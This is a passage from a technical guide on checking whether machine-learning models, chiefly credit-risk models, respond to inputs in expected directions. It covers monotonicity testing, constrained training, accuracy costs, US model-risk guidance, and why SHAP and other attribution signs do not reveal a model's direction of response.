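4. Generate variations of that pair, for example by sending one of its members down a different branch of the tree.
5. Run all these pairs on the real model. Any violation there is genuine, however rough the imitation.
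6. If there is none, add the real model's predictions for these pairs to the tree's training data and start again from step 2.

Sharma and Wehrheim tested 90 models, made by training nine algorithms on ten datasets, with a limit of about 1,000 pairs per model. The directed search found violations in 68 models. A random method that spreads its pairs out as widely as possible found them in 58, and a standard tool for random software testing found them in 42. The directed search was also the fastest on every model. But a random method found violations in nine models where the directed search found none, so at least 77 of the 90 were not monotone. Those nine came from two datasets that the algorithms had trouble learning, and Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the trees approximated these models poorly. When time allows, it is worth running a random search as well as the directed one.

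These counts include only changes in the predicted class, such as "medium loan", and leave out changes in probability too small to alter it. Sharma and Wehrheim chose which inputs should be monotone, based on earlier work and their own assumptions about each subject. Eight of the ten logistic regressions failed. A two-class logistic regression can fail only if a coefficient has the unexpected sign, which a checker could have found by reading the coefficients, without any search.

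One of the nine algorithms was LightGBM, a program for training boosted trees, with monotonicity constraints switched on. It should have produced no violations, but the directed search found some in two of its ten models. Both random methods missed them. Models trained with these constraints therefore still need to be tested.

### Proving that no counterexample exists

Monotonicity is easy to prove for some models. In an additive model, checking one applicant's curve for debt is enough. For a single decision tree, a program can compare every pair of leaves that two applications differing only in debt could reach. A forest or boosted model adds up hundreds of trees, and the number of leaf combinations quickly becomes enormous.

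For a neural network, a verifier takes two copies of the network, gives them the same inputs except for a higher debt in the second copy, and uses a solver to check whether the second output can be lower. If the solver finishes, it either returns a pair of inputs for which this happens or proves that there is none.

An exact check for monotonicity may not finish in any reasonable time. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that verifying monotonicity is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already shown this for a more general kind of monotonicity rule. In a co-NP problem, a short piece of evidence can disprove a false claim, as a single pair of inputs that violates monotonicity does here. "Complete" means that any method that always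 solved this problem quickly could be used to solve every other problem in co-NP quickly. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

Wurm's proof starts from a standard example of a hard problem, which is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Wurm turns the formula into a network g whose output is positive somewhere if such an assignment exists and zero everywhere otherwise. Wurm then adds an input t, between 0 and 1, and makes the output max(0, g − t). If g is always zero, the output is zero for every t, so the network is monotone in t. If g equals 0.7 at some point, raising t from 0 to 0.7 lowers the output from 0.7 to 0. Checking whether this network is monotone increasing in t therefore solves the original problem.

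For networks with S-shaped (sigmoid) units, the problem is at least as hard and probably harder. These results describe the worst case, and many networks may be much easier to check. Wurm points out that existing solvers that certify a network's robustness to small input changes can also check monotonicity. Still, the results are a good reason to build monotonicity in during training.

### Building monotonicity into the model

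**Boosted trees.** A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many trees, so it is monotone if every tree is. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, describes how the main programs achieve this. XGBoost and LightGBM restrict the splits a tree may make and put bounds on the values in its leaves. Suppose the program is considering a split at a debt of 25:

1. It calculates the best value for each side, say −0.2 for lower debts and +0.4 for higher ones. These are in the expected order, so it accepts the split. If the order were reversed, it would reject it.
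2. It sets a boundary between the two values, for example halfway, at 0.1.
3. It keeps every later leaf on the low-debt side at or below 0.1, and every later leaf on the high-debt side at or above 0.1.

The third step matters because later splits can undo the first. If the program next divides the low-debt applicants by income, the best value for the poorest might be +0.3. Without the bound, their predicted risk could fall when their debt passed 25. CatBoost, a third program, instead adjusts the leaf values after each round of training. None of the three can constrain a categorical input such as housing, because its categories have no natural order.

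**Neural networks.** Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and usually applies an increasing function. If no connection on any path from debt to the output has a negative weight, raising the debt can't lower the output. The modeller first reverses the sign of any input that should lower the risk, such as income. To keep a weight positive, the modeller can write it as e^v and let training choose v freely. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) does this in a network that learns a curve for each connection. Each coefficient of a curve equals the previous one plus an exponential, so the coefficients increase and the curve always rises.

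With ReLU units, non-negative weights only produce curves that stay straight or get steeper, so the network can't represent a rise in risk that levels off. Min-max networks solve this by taking minimums and maximums of rising lines. Another solution is a lattice, a table of outputs at grid points with interpolation between them. A lattice is monotone in debt if each number in the table is at least as high as its neighbour at the next lower debt. But the tables grow quickly with the number of inputs, and 20 inputs need more than a million numbers even with only two grid points per input.

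A modeller can also keep the network's structure and penalise slopes in the wrong direction during training. Chen and Ye compute the slopes at evenly spaced points, add the squared wrong-way slopes to the training loss, and raise the penalty's weight until the penalty reaches zero. A zero penalty rules out wrong-way slopes only at the points checked. Chen and Ye's networks are sums of functions of a few inputs each, so a fine grid can cover each function fairly well. In a network that mixes 20 inputs, a grid would leave most of the space unchecked.

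A monotonicity penalty can also penalise the wrong thing. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) fits a straight line to the model's predictions and penalises increases smaller than those along the line. This discourages curves that rise and then level off, even though they are monotone. The method also compares different cases without holding their other inputs fixed, so it acts on the association between an input and the predictions. Its formula does not force the fitted line to slope upwards.

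*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) alternates between a solver and training. The solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity, then the training program penalises that violation and adjusts the weights. These steps repeat until the solver proves that no violating pair remains. Searching the whole network would take too long, so the method adds two much simpler functions that set lower and upper limits on the network's internal values. The solver considers every internal value within those limits, and if none leads to a violation, the network can't produce one either. However, the method sometimes corrects violations that the actual network would never have made.

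On nine artificial tasks with one input each, this procedure always reached zero violations, even though the target curves often fell in places. Those tasks are far simpler than credit modeling. On three real datasets, the team also enforced a fairness rule that limits how much a prediction may change with race, and again ended with no violations.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Koklev trained boosted trees on five public credit datasets, with and without constraints, using all three programs. The measures of accuracy included the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter, and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A lower Brier score is better. The table shows averages over the three programs.

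| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs with a constraint | Relative loss of AUC | Relative rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

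The constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. The German test set has only 300 cases, so its small average loss is indistinguishable from zero, and one program did slightly better with constraints. Performance fell much more on the Polish data, especially for the predicted probabilities, which a bank needs for setting prices and capital. The loss looks modest if measured by AUC alone. Koklev suggests that the loss is larger when the constraints conflict with the true relationships or when the constrained inputs are especially informative. With 41 constraints on financial ratios, some of the assumed directions may be wrong for some companies, but the comparison doesn't identify which.

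Chen and Ye trained neural networks on Give Me Some Credit and also found that enforcing monotonicity did not reduce predictive performance. The AUC was 79.5% for an ordinary network and 80.2% for their constrained one.

A correct constraint can improve predictions by ruling out patterns that arise by chance. Krasnov and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which the outcome rose with all six inputs. The median squared error was 0.05 for the monotone network and about 16,000 for the same type of network without the constraint. An error that large suggests the unconstrained design was unstable, so a more stable one would have narrowed the gap. On real data they compared their network mainly with other monotone networks, and those comparisons don't show how much accuracy is lost by adding the constraint.

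Salim and colleagues report that their penalty improved predictions of taxi-style rides in Chicago. They tested four networks with a penalty on each of five inputs, and the squared error fell in 19 of the 20 combinations. But the average absolute error rose in eight of them, including all five for one network. They also tried five penalty weights per combination and reported the best. In one case the squared error was 14.4 without a penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4. With swings like that, some of the reported gains are probably luck.

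### What a constraint cannot show

A constrained model responds in the expected direction because the modeller required it to, and it would do so even if the expectation were wrong. Suppose the loan officers are right about people without a credit history, and 1,000 applicants with no debt default 30% of the time, while 1,000 with small debts default 20% of the time. A model that sees only debt, and can't lower its predicted risk as debt rises, can do no better than predict 25% for both groups. It passes the monotonicity test, but its prediction is off by 5 percentage points for each group. Adding a separate yes-or-no input for credit history would let the lender keep the constraint on debt without this error.

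A model can also use unconstrained inputs to reproduce the pattern that a constraint was meant to remove. Say an unconstrained model of risk has the term −0.02 × debt (in thousands), contrary to expectation, and applicants in the records have one credit card for every 10 thousand of debt. If the modeller forbids a negative effect of debt, training can replace the term with −0.2 × cards, which leaves predictions for the recorded applicants unchanged. A sweep of debt is now flat, which the constraint permits, but an applicant who takes out another card and borrows 10 thousand on it still gets a lower predicted risk. To detect this, the checker should sweep debt and cards together, and compare average predictions for applicants with high and low debt before and after adding the constraint.

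A similar problem arises with inputs calculated from debt, such as the debt-to-income ratio. Unless the ratio has a constraint too, the final prediction may still fall as debt rises. The test should therefore start from the application form and include every calculation that follows.

Kriuk measured how much other inputs can compensate when some are constrained, using 26,681 records of fires in Europe and Asia. The models predicted a fire's severity class from temperature, humidity, wind, rain and location. They were scored by macro-F1, which weights each class equally and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Kriuk constrained the four weather inputs to their textbook directions, so that more heat or wind could only raise the predicted severity and more humidity or rain could only lower it.

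| Inputs | No constraint | Weather constrained | Weather removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and location | 0.832 | 0.782 | 0.703 |
| Weather only | 0.736 | 0.384 | 0.313 (always predicts the commonest class) |

The constraint worsens performance by only 0.05 when the model includes location, but by 0.35 when it doesn't, which is enough to remove most of what the weather inputs contribute. Location provides much of the same information as the weather inputs, so a model that includes it loses little when the constraint limits how it can use the weather.

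Kriuk also proves that a constraint can never reduce performance more than removing the constrained inputs would, because a model that ignores an input satisfies any constraint on its direction. If other inputs can replace the constrained ones, even a constraint with the wrong sign barely reduces performance. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the sign is right, while a drop almost as large as the one from removing the inputs is evidence against it. A small drop also doesn't mean that the unconstrained model was already behaving well. In the model with location, about 48% of the small steps that changed the output went against the textbook direction.

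The limit applies to the best possible models, and trained models fall short of it by varying amounts. Kriuk used a single random seed and estimates that differences below 0.022 are too small to interpret. When the test fires came from different areas than the training fires, the drop in performance with location was 0.014, which is below that threshold.

Before relying on a constraint, a modeller can fit one model with the inputs in question and another without them. If the two are about equally accurate, a constrained model's accuracy can't help decide which sign is right, so other evidence is needed. Whether a constraint is the right fix depends on what caused the unexpected direction.

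### Does regulation require monotone credit models?

Papers on monotone models often mention regulation as a motive. Wurm writes that regulation requires monotone models in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, but cites no rule. Koklev makes the weaker claim that transparency rules, including the European Union's data protection law, give lenders strong incentives to use interpretable models.

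The current US guidance on bank models doesn't prescribe checking the direction in which a model responds to its inputs. The Federal Reserve issued this guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), jointly with two other federal bank regulators on April 17, 2026. It replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its sections on developing, validating and monitoring models don't mention monotonicity. The closest passage concerns conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design and assumptions make sense. It says that evaluating the theory behind a model may be important in some cases, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. A direction check could serve as an interpretability measure.

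The guidance also states that it sets no enforceable standards and that regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. It covers AI models such as a boosted-tree credit model, but excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a chatbot that assesses loan applications, because the technology is too new and fast-changing.

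US rules against credit discrimination, European law and insurance regulation are separate from SR 26-2, and some of them may restrict how a model can respond to particular inputs. A lender that says the law requires a constraint should be able to name the provision.

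## What the sign of an attribution score says

A bank that turns down a loan application often wants to put a number on each reason, such as how much the late payments added to the predicted risk and how much the applicant's income reduced it. An attribution score is such a number, assigned to one input for one prediction. SHAP, one of the most popular methods for computing these scores, gives each one a plus or minus sign. A plus sign for debt means that the applicant's debt, compared with other people's, pushed the predicted risk up. It doesn't mean that more debt would push the risk up further, so the signs can't be checked directly against the lender's table of expected directions. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) says of SHAP that "positive values increase the prediction, while negative values decrease it", which is correct only as a comparison with other people's values.

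### Sharing out a prediction

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a prediction, we start with every input at a baseline value, switch the inputs one at a time to their values in the case being explained, and record how much the output changes at each switch. The size of a change can depend on the order of the switches, so an input's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders when that input is switched.

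The function f = x1 + x2 − 3 × x1 × x2 outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0), 1 when only one input has switched to 1, and −1 at the case (1, 1), where both have.

| Order | Change when x1 switches | Change when x2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | +1 | −2 |
| x2 first | −2 | +1 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each input gets a score of −0.5, and the two scores add up to −1, the difference between the case's output and the baseline's. Yet raising either input alone from the baseline increases the output by 1. The score is negative because it averages that rise of 1 with the fall of 2 that occurs when the other input has already been raised.

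For d inputs, let S be a set of inputs that have already switched and v(S) the output at that point. The score of input j is

φⱼ = Σ over all S without j of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and each case has weight ½.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the prediction, a missing input gets a score of zero, and an input's score can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. None of these properties describes how the prediction changes when an input rises from its present value.

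An input can also score zero and still affect the output. In Raskutti and colleagues' two-coin example, the output is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. Suppose both coins show heads and the baseline is two tails. Switching a coin from tails to heads raises the output if that coin is switched first and lowers it if it is switched second, so both coins score zero. But turning over either coin would change the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, point to a study of clinical trials that mistakenly took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

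### Why a negative score can go with a rising output

SHAP usually compares a case with a baseline distribution, such as the training data, instead of a single baseline case. The scores then add up to the difference between the case's prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with coefficients wⱼ, the usual version of SHAP gives

φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

Suppose f = 2x and x averages 5 in the baseline distribution. A case at x = 3 has a score of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, although the output rises with x everywhere. The score is negative because x is below its average.

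The same thing happens in the loan model. Suppose the average applicant has 1 late payment, an income of 60 and a debt of 30, which gives an average log-odds of −0.8. The applicant with 2 late payments, an income of 50 and a debt of 20 has log-odds of −0.4. The scores account for the difference of 0.4:

| Input | Coefficient | Applicant minus average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
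| Income (thousands) | −0.02 | −10 | +0.2 |
| Debt (thousands) | +0.03 | −10 | −0.3 |

Two of the three scores have the opposite sign from their coefficients. Someone who checked the scores against the lender's table would report two violations, even though the model has none. An applicant who borrowed more because of the −0.3 score would raise their own predicted risk.

The signs also depend on the baseline. If the bank compares this applicant only with approved applicants, whose debts average 10, the score for debt changes from −0.3 to +0.3, even though the model and the applicant are the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several common baselines, including all zeros, the average case and samples from the training data, and recommends stating in reports which one was used.

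For a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution score by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the coefficient (−0.3 / −10 = 0.03). This isn't guaranteed to work for more complicated models.

### How SHAP fills in absent inputs

To calculate v(S), the software needs a value for every input. For inputs that have not switched yet, it takes values from the baseline distribution and averages the outputs. There are two main ways to do this.

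The interventional version draws the absent inputs from all the baseline cases, whatever the values of the inputs in S. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known inputs. If S contains a debt of 30, the conditional version uses the incomes of people who owe 30. The two versions agree when the inputs are independent, but otherwise they can give very different scores.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a function that ignores one of its inputs. Let f = x1, and suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal, with half the cases at 0 and half at 1. The average output is ½. For a case at (1, 1), the conditional version works as follows:

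1. If x2 switches first, the software knows that x2 = 1, so x1 must also be 1. The expected output rises from ½ to 1.
2. If x2 switches second, the output is already 1 and doesn't change.
3. The score of x2 is therefore the average of ½ and 0, which is ¼.

In the interventional version, knowing x2 doesn't affect the values drawn for x1, so x2 scores zero and x1 scores the full ½.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but mostly computed the interventional one as an approximation, because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition, because a prediction function's output depends only on the numbers it receives, and changing one of those numbers doesn't change the others. "Interventional" here refers to changing the model's inputs, whereas *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" for versions that account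 for how the inputs affect one another in the world.

The conditional version can credit an unused input, and it can also produce a slope in the wrong direction. In the earlier lender example, borrowers either earn 30 and owe 5 or earn 100 and owe 30, so debt reveals income. The high earners' log-odds are about 0.33 below the average, and the conditional version splits this equally, giving debt and income about −0.16 each. For the low earners, both scores are about +0.16. A plot of the debt scores against debt therefore slopes downwards, although the loan model predicts a higher risk for anyone whose debt rises. The interventional version gives the high earners +0.375 for debt and −0.70 for income, and its plot slopes upwards.

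Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both versions for different purposes. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input. The interventional version gave it no credit, but the conditional version did, and adding it to the list lowered the other inputs' scores. This could help an auditor find out whether a model indirectly uses a sensitive characteristic that its builders left out. (The model's predicted risk fell as blood pressure rose, which the paper reports without comment. A doctor with a table of expected directions would want to know why.)

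In a second test, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from the lending company LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by score and replaced up to ten with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was guaranteed, because setting an input of a linear model to its average removes exactly its interventional score from the log-odds. In a third test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the relevant genes with the conditional scores, because those scores spread credit over genes that vary together. A biologist looking for genes to study may prefer that, but a lender checking its own model should use the interventional version.

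A drawback of the interventional version is that it runs the model on combinations that may never occur, because it pairs the applicant's debt with other people's incomes. Partial dependence plots have the same drawback.

### Reading beeswarm and dependence plots

A single score compares one case with the baseline, but plotting many cases together can show a direction. The most common plot, the beeswarm, has a row for each input and a dot in each row for every case. A dot's horizontal position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the input's value, typically red for high and blue for low. If the red dots in the debt row are mostly on the right and the blue ones on the left, applicants with more debt tend to have higher SHAP values for debt.

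*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) uses such a plot for a model of heart disease. Predicted risk rises with age, and the guide takes the variation in the scores as a sign that age interacts with other inputs. It also warns that the dots for a small but clinically important group can disappear among those for the majority.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises beeswarms for showing a curve as a strip of dots, which loses the most information when the curve oscillates. For example, if predicted risk rises with debt, dips between 30 and 40, then rises again, the blue dots are still on the left and the red ones on the right. Only some dots of intermediate colour are out of order, and few readers would notice them. *InstaSHAP* recommends looking at the full curve for each input instead.

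A dependence plot comes closer to showing the direction of a model's response. It puts the input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, with one dot for each case. In an additive model, where f = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), interventional SHAP values give the correct direction. Switching input j to the case's value changes the output by fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ, regardless of which inputs have already been switched, so that change is the SHAP value. All the dots therefore lie on one curve, which has the same shape as every applicant's ICE curve. In the loan model, the SHAP values for debt rise by 0.03 for each extra thousand of debt, even though they are negative for applicants with below-average debt.

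If cases with the same debt have different debt scores, the model isn't additive, and debt interacts with another input. To help find that input, some software plots the scores and colours the dots according to the value of a second input.

### When the plot rises and the prediction falls

SHAP divides the effect of an interaction between the inputs involved, and this can give a dependence plot the wrong direction. Suppose the loan model includes the term −0.0008 × income × debt, the average income is 25, and one applicant earns 40. Each extra thousand of debt then changes:

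- the applicant's log-odds by 0.03 − 0.0008 × 40 = −0.002
- the log-odds of someone with an average income by 0.03 − 0.0008 × 25 = +0.01
- the applicant's SHAP value for debt by the average of these two slopes, +0.004
- the applicant's SHAP value for income by −0.006, although the income stays the same

The two SHAP values together change by −0.002, which matches the change in the prediction. But a dependence plot for debt shows only the +0.004 change in debt's SHAP value. Among applicants who earn 40, that value rises with debt even though every one of their predictions falls.

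Günther and colleagues found an example of this in a real model. They trained a boosted-tree model on hospital data to predict heart disease, then plotted the SHAP values for age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The SHAP values rose with age, but when the team increased the patient's age and kept the other inputs fixed, the predicted risk fell. A doctor who saw only the plot would naturally expect it to rise.

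This is probably because other SHAP values also changed with age. Among those patients, the scores for having chest pain during exercise ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so they depended on other inputs, possibly including age. The team also trained a random forest, for which age scores were positive for some patients and negative for others of almost the same age. For a third model, which was additive, the dots lay on a single curve that exactly matched the change in the patient's prediction.

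Their card for SHAP adds two dotted lines to the dependence plot, which form an envelope around the possible responses. The software draws them in four steps:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, and note the range of ages among them.
2. Draw each patient's ICE curve for age over that range.
3. Move each curve up or down so that it passes through that patient's dot.
4. At each age, mark the highest and lowest of these curves.

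If the envelope is narrow, the dots roughly show how each patient's prediction would change with age. For the patient whose prediction fell while the dots rose, the envelope was very wide, so the card included a warning that the plot did not describe the response. The envelope can also establish a direction. If the lower line at age 60 is above the upper line at age 40, every patient's curve must be higher at 60 than at 40, though it may dip in between.

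Günther and colleagues also prove that a model is close to additive in a region if each input's SHAP values there depend almost entirely on that input's own value. If the average leftover variance is at most ε for each of d inputs, some additive model matches the predictions with a mean squared error of at most d² × ε. This limit can be loose. With ten inputs and a leftover standard deviation of about 0.03, ε is about 0.001 and the root mean squared error could be as large as 0.3, about the size of a large SHAP value for this model.

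The envelope consists of ICE curves, so a checker who has computed it can already answer the question about direction in the lender's table without the SHAP values. The card is more useful to a hospital that already gives its doctors SHAP plots and wants to warn them when a plot is misleading.

### Important inputs without a direction

Many reports leave out the signs altogether and rank the inputs by their average absolute SHAP value. Like a Sobol index, such a ranking measures only size. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that an input can rank first without having any overall direction. Let

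f = a × (x1² − 1) + c × x2

where x1 and x2 are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and x1 is symmetric around zero. If a is large enough compared with c, x1 has the higher average absolute score. But with a positive a, the output falls as x1 rises towards zero and rises after that, so the best straight line through the outputs is flat in x1.

The φ-table is a proposed addition to the SHAP ranking. It summarizes a linear regression of the model's predictions on the highest-ranked inputs. The table lists each coefficient with its confidence interval, and it also shows how much of the variation in the predictions the regression explains. If an interval includes zero, the input has no clear direction in this summary.

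In 100 simulated datasets, an average of 56% of the top-ranked inputs had no clear direction. Only two of the eight inputs were designed to have plain linear effects, so the 56% is evidence that the problem can occur, but not an estimate of how common it is. The regression always got the signs of those two inputs right, but it assigned a strong direction to inputs designed to have none about 7% of the time.

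Kim and colleagues also trained random forests on seven real datasets. All the top-ranked inputs had a clear direction in the models of aircraft-wing noise and power-plant output, but only 64% did in the model of bicycle rentals. The regression explained 98% of the variation in the power-plant model's predictions and 40% in the bicycle model's. In another test, the team kept the real inputs but generated the outcomes from known formulas. The estimated signs matched the reference signs every time on three datasets and 75% of the time on California house prices.

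Even a clear sign in a φ-table describes an average, so some applicants' curves may go the other way. The regression also leaves out the lower-ranked inputs, which can reverse a sign, as leaving out income did for debt. The φ-table is a better summary than a bare ranking, but it can't replace sweeps for individual applicants.

### Integrated Gradients and LIME

Integrated Gradients is a similar method for models that have slopes, such as neural networks. It moves in a straight line from a baseline case to the case in question, averages the slope of each input along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the input moved:

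score of input j = (xⱼ − baselineⱼ) × average slope in xⱼ along the line

For f = x1 + x2 − 3 × x1 × x2, the slope in x1 is 1 − 3 × x2. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), this slope falls from 1 to −2 and averages −0.5, which is the Integrated Gradients score for x1 and also its Shapley value. The two methods can differ, as they do for f = x1² × x2 between the same points, where the Shapley values are ½ each and Integrated Gradients gives ⅔ to x1 and ⅓ to x2. In both methods, the sign depends on whether the case is above or below the baseline.

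LIME fits a simple linear model to the real model's outputs on cases near the one being explained. The meaning of the coefficients' signs depends on how LIME creates those cases. If it adds small random amounts to numerical inputs, the coefficients are approximate slopes, and their signs estimate the local direction of the model's response. For text and images, it usually removes words or greys out patches, so each coefficient estimates how the output differs when a word or patch is present rather than absent. Lundberg and Lee showed that this second kind of regression produces Shapley values if the combinations of present and absent features receive the right weights, and their program Kernel SHAP uses this result to estimate them.

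The table compares the scores with the slope at the case itself. In the last column, the scores and slopes are for x1.

| Method | f = 2x at x = 3, baseline 5 | f = x² − x at x = 1, baseline 0 | f = x1 + x2 − 3 × x1 × x2 at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | −4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Slope at the case | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| LIME with small random changes | about +2 | about +1 | about −2 |

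Like SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME can give a non-zero score to a suppressor variable, as Haufe and colleagues point out.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in general, no rule can extract the direction of a model's response to an input from that input's attribution score. Their theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction. Second, in an additive model, each input's score is the one it would get if its own part of the sum were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for suitably smooth models.

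The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the case the user is asking about, as training data almost always do. It also assumes that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size do.

The proof builds two models that behave in opposite ways near the case but have the same attribution score. Suppose the case is at x = 0, the baseline is a single case at x = 3, and the user wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls as x goes from −1 to 1.

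- The first model rises: f = x up to x = 1. From there it falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 3.
- The second model falls: f = −x up to x = 1. From there it stays at −1.

Both models output 0 at the case and −1 at the baseline, so both scores are 0 − (−1) = +1. Changing either model's output at x = 3 could give it any other score without altering its behaviour near the case. The same is true with a baseline distribution instead of a single baseline, because changing the model far from the case changes the average prediction.

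If a rule uses only the score, the lowest rates at which it recognises rising models and falling models can't add up to more than 100%, which tossing a coin already achieves. The proof covers the interventional version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to future work.

The two models above have only one input, so they are additive. A plot of scores over the whole range of x would therefore show each curve correctly, consistent with the earlier result on dependence plots, but one score from one case would not show which curve it came from.

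The theorem is about the worst case, and real models might rarely behave this way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the sign misleads in a simple family of models, f = a × xⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the slope is n × a − 1. When n = 2 and a = 1, the slope is +1 and the model's output is 0. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the average baseline output is 0.6, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which has the wrong sign.

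Over all values of a, they found that the score and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. The calculation in their proof gives at least 28.6%, but it assumes that the baseline values average zero, which the stated result doesn't mention. If n = 2 and the baseline values average 0.7, with the same average square of 0.6, the share falls to about 8%. How often the score's sign is misleading therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

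### Experiments with retrained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and had similar accuracy. They took 20 test cases and raised and lowered each numerical input by up to 10% of its range. If the average output was higher for the increases than for the decreases, they counted the true direction as rising. They then predicted the direction from the attribution score, calling it "rising" if the score was above a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds.

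SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some of the tabular datasets, plain gradients, LIME and a method that averages nearby gradients did much better. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

These results are good evidence against reading the sign of a score as a direction, but weaker evidence that trained networks behave like the models in the proof. The threshold rule would also fail on a linear model, where the score is the coefficient times the input's difference from the average. If the input is spread symmetrically, half the cases have a score with the wrong sign. A fairer test would have divided each score by that difference first. Consistent with this explanation, the team found that Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was the lowest value of every input instead of the average.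 No case lies below that baseline, so the sign of the score is the sign of the average slope along the line.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Bilodeau and colleagues name three situations in which a user can still find the direction. In a linear model, every method they consider recovers the response if the user accounts for the baseline. In any model that has a slope at the case, the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, though how small depends on the model. A user can also always change the input and run the model again.

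They also calculate how many runs it takes to check whether the model responds to an input at all. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, a response of a given size must span a certain range of input values, so randomly chosen values will eventually land in it. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in the output when the input moves by up to 5%. By their formula, testing five random values of a single input detects such a response about 92% of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs changed together, so searching all combinations of ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

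A direction check changes one input at a time, so the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and 20 values for each, it takes 400 runs per case. An exact Shapley value for one of those inputs involves more than 500,000 sets of the other inputs, though fast methods exist for trees and other special models. In their tabular experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues estimated SHAP from 100 baseline cases and 500 sets of inputs, which can take up to 50,000 runs per case.

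## Checking directions when the input is text

Testing a model's response to a debt is easy, because a computer can change 20 to 30, leave the rest of the application alone and run the model again. But suppose the lender's model also takes as input a letter in which the applicant explains the late payments, and the loan officers expect the letter's politeness to make no difference. Because no number in the letter represents politeness, someone has to rewrite the letter, and the politer version will probably also be longer, more formal and better spelled. If the predicted risk then falls, any of those changes could be the reason.

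Language models often give different answers to the same text from one run to the next, and different answers to two texts that mean the same thing. A change in the output may therefore be due to the particular run or wording rather than to a change in what the text means.

### Writing an expectation for an edit

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, included direction checks in CheckList, a method for testing language software. In a directional expectation test, the checker edits many texts in the same way, states which way the output should move, and counts the texts for which it moves the other way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make a model rate the tweet as more positive. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues counted a failure only if the score rose by more than 0.1.

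Adding a sentence leaves the original words unchanged but makes the text longer. A checker can control for the extra length by adding a neutral sentence of similar length to a second copy of the original, then comparing the model's outputs for the two edited copies.

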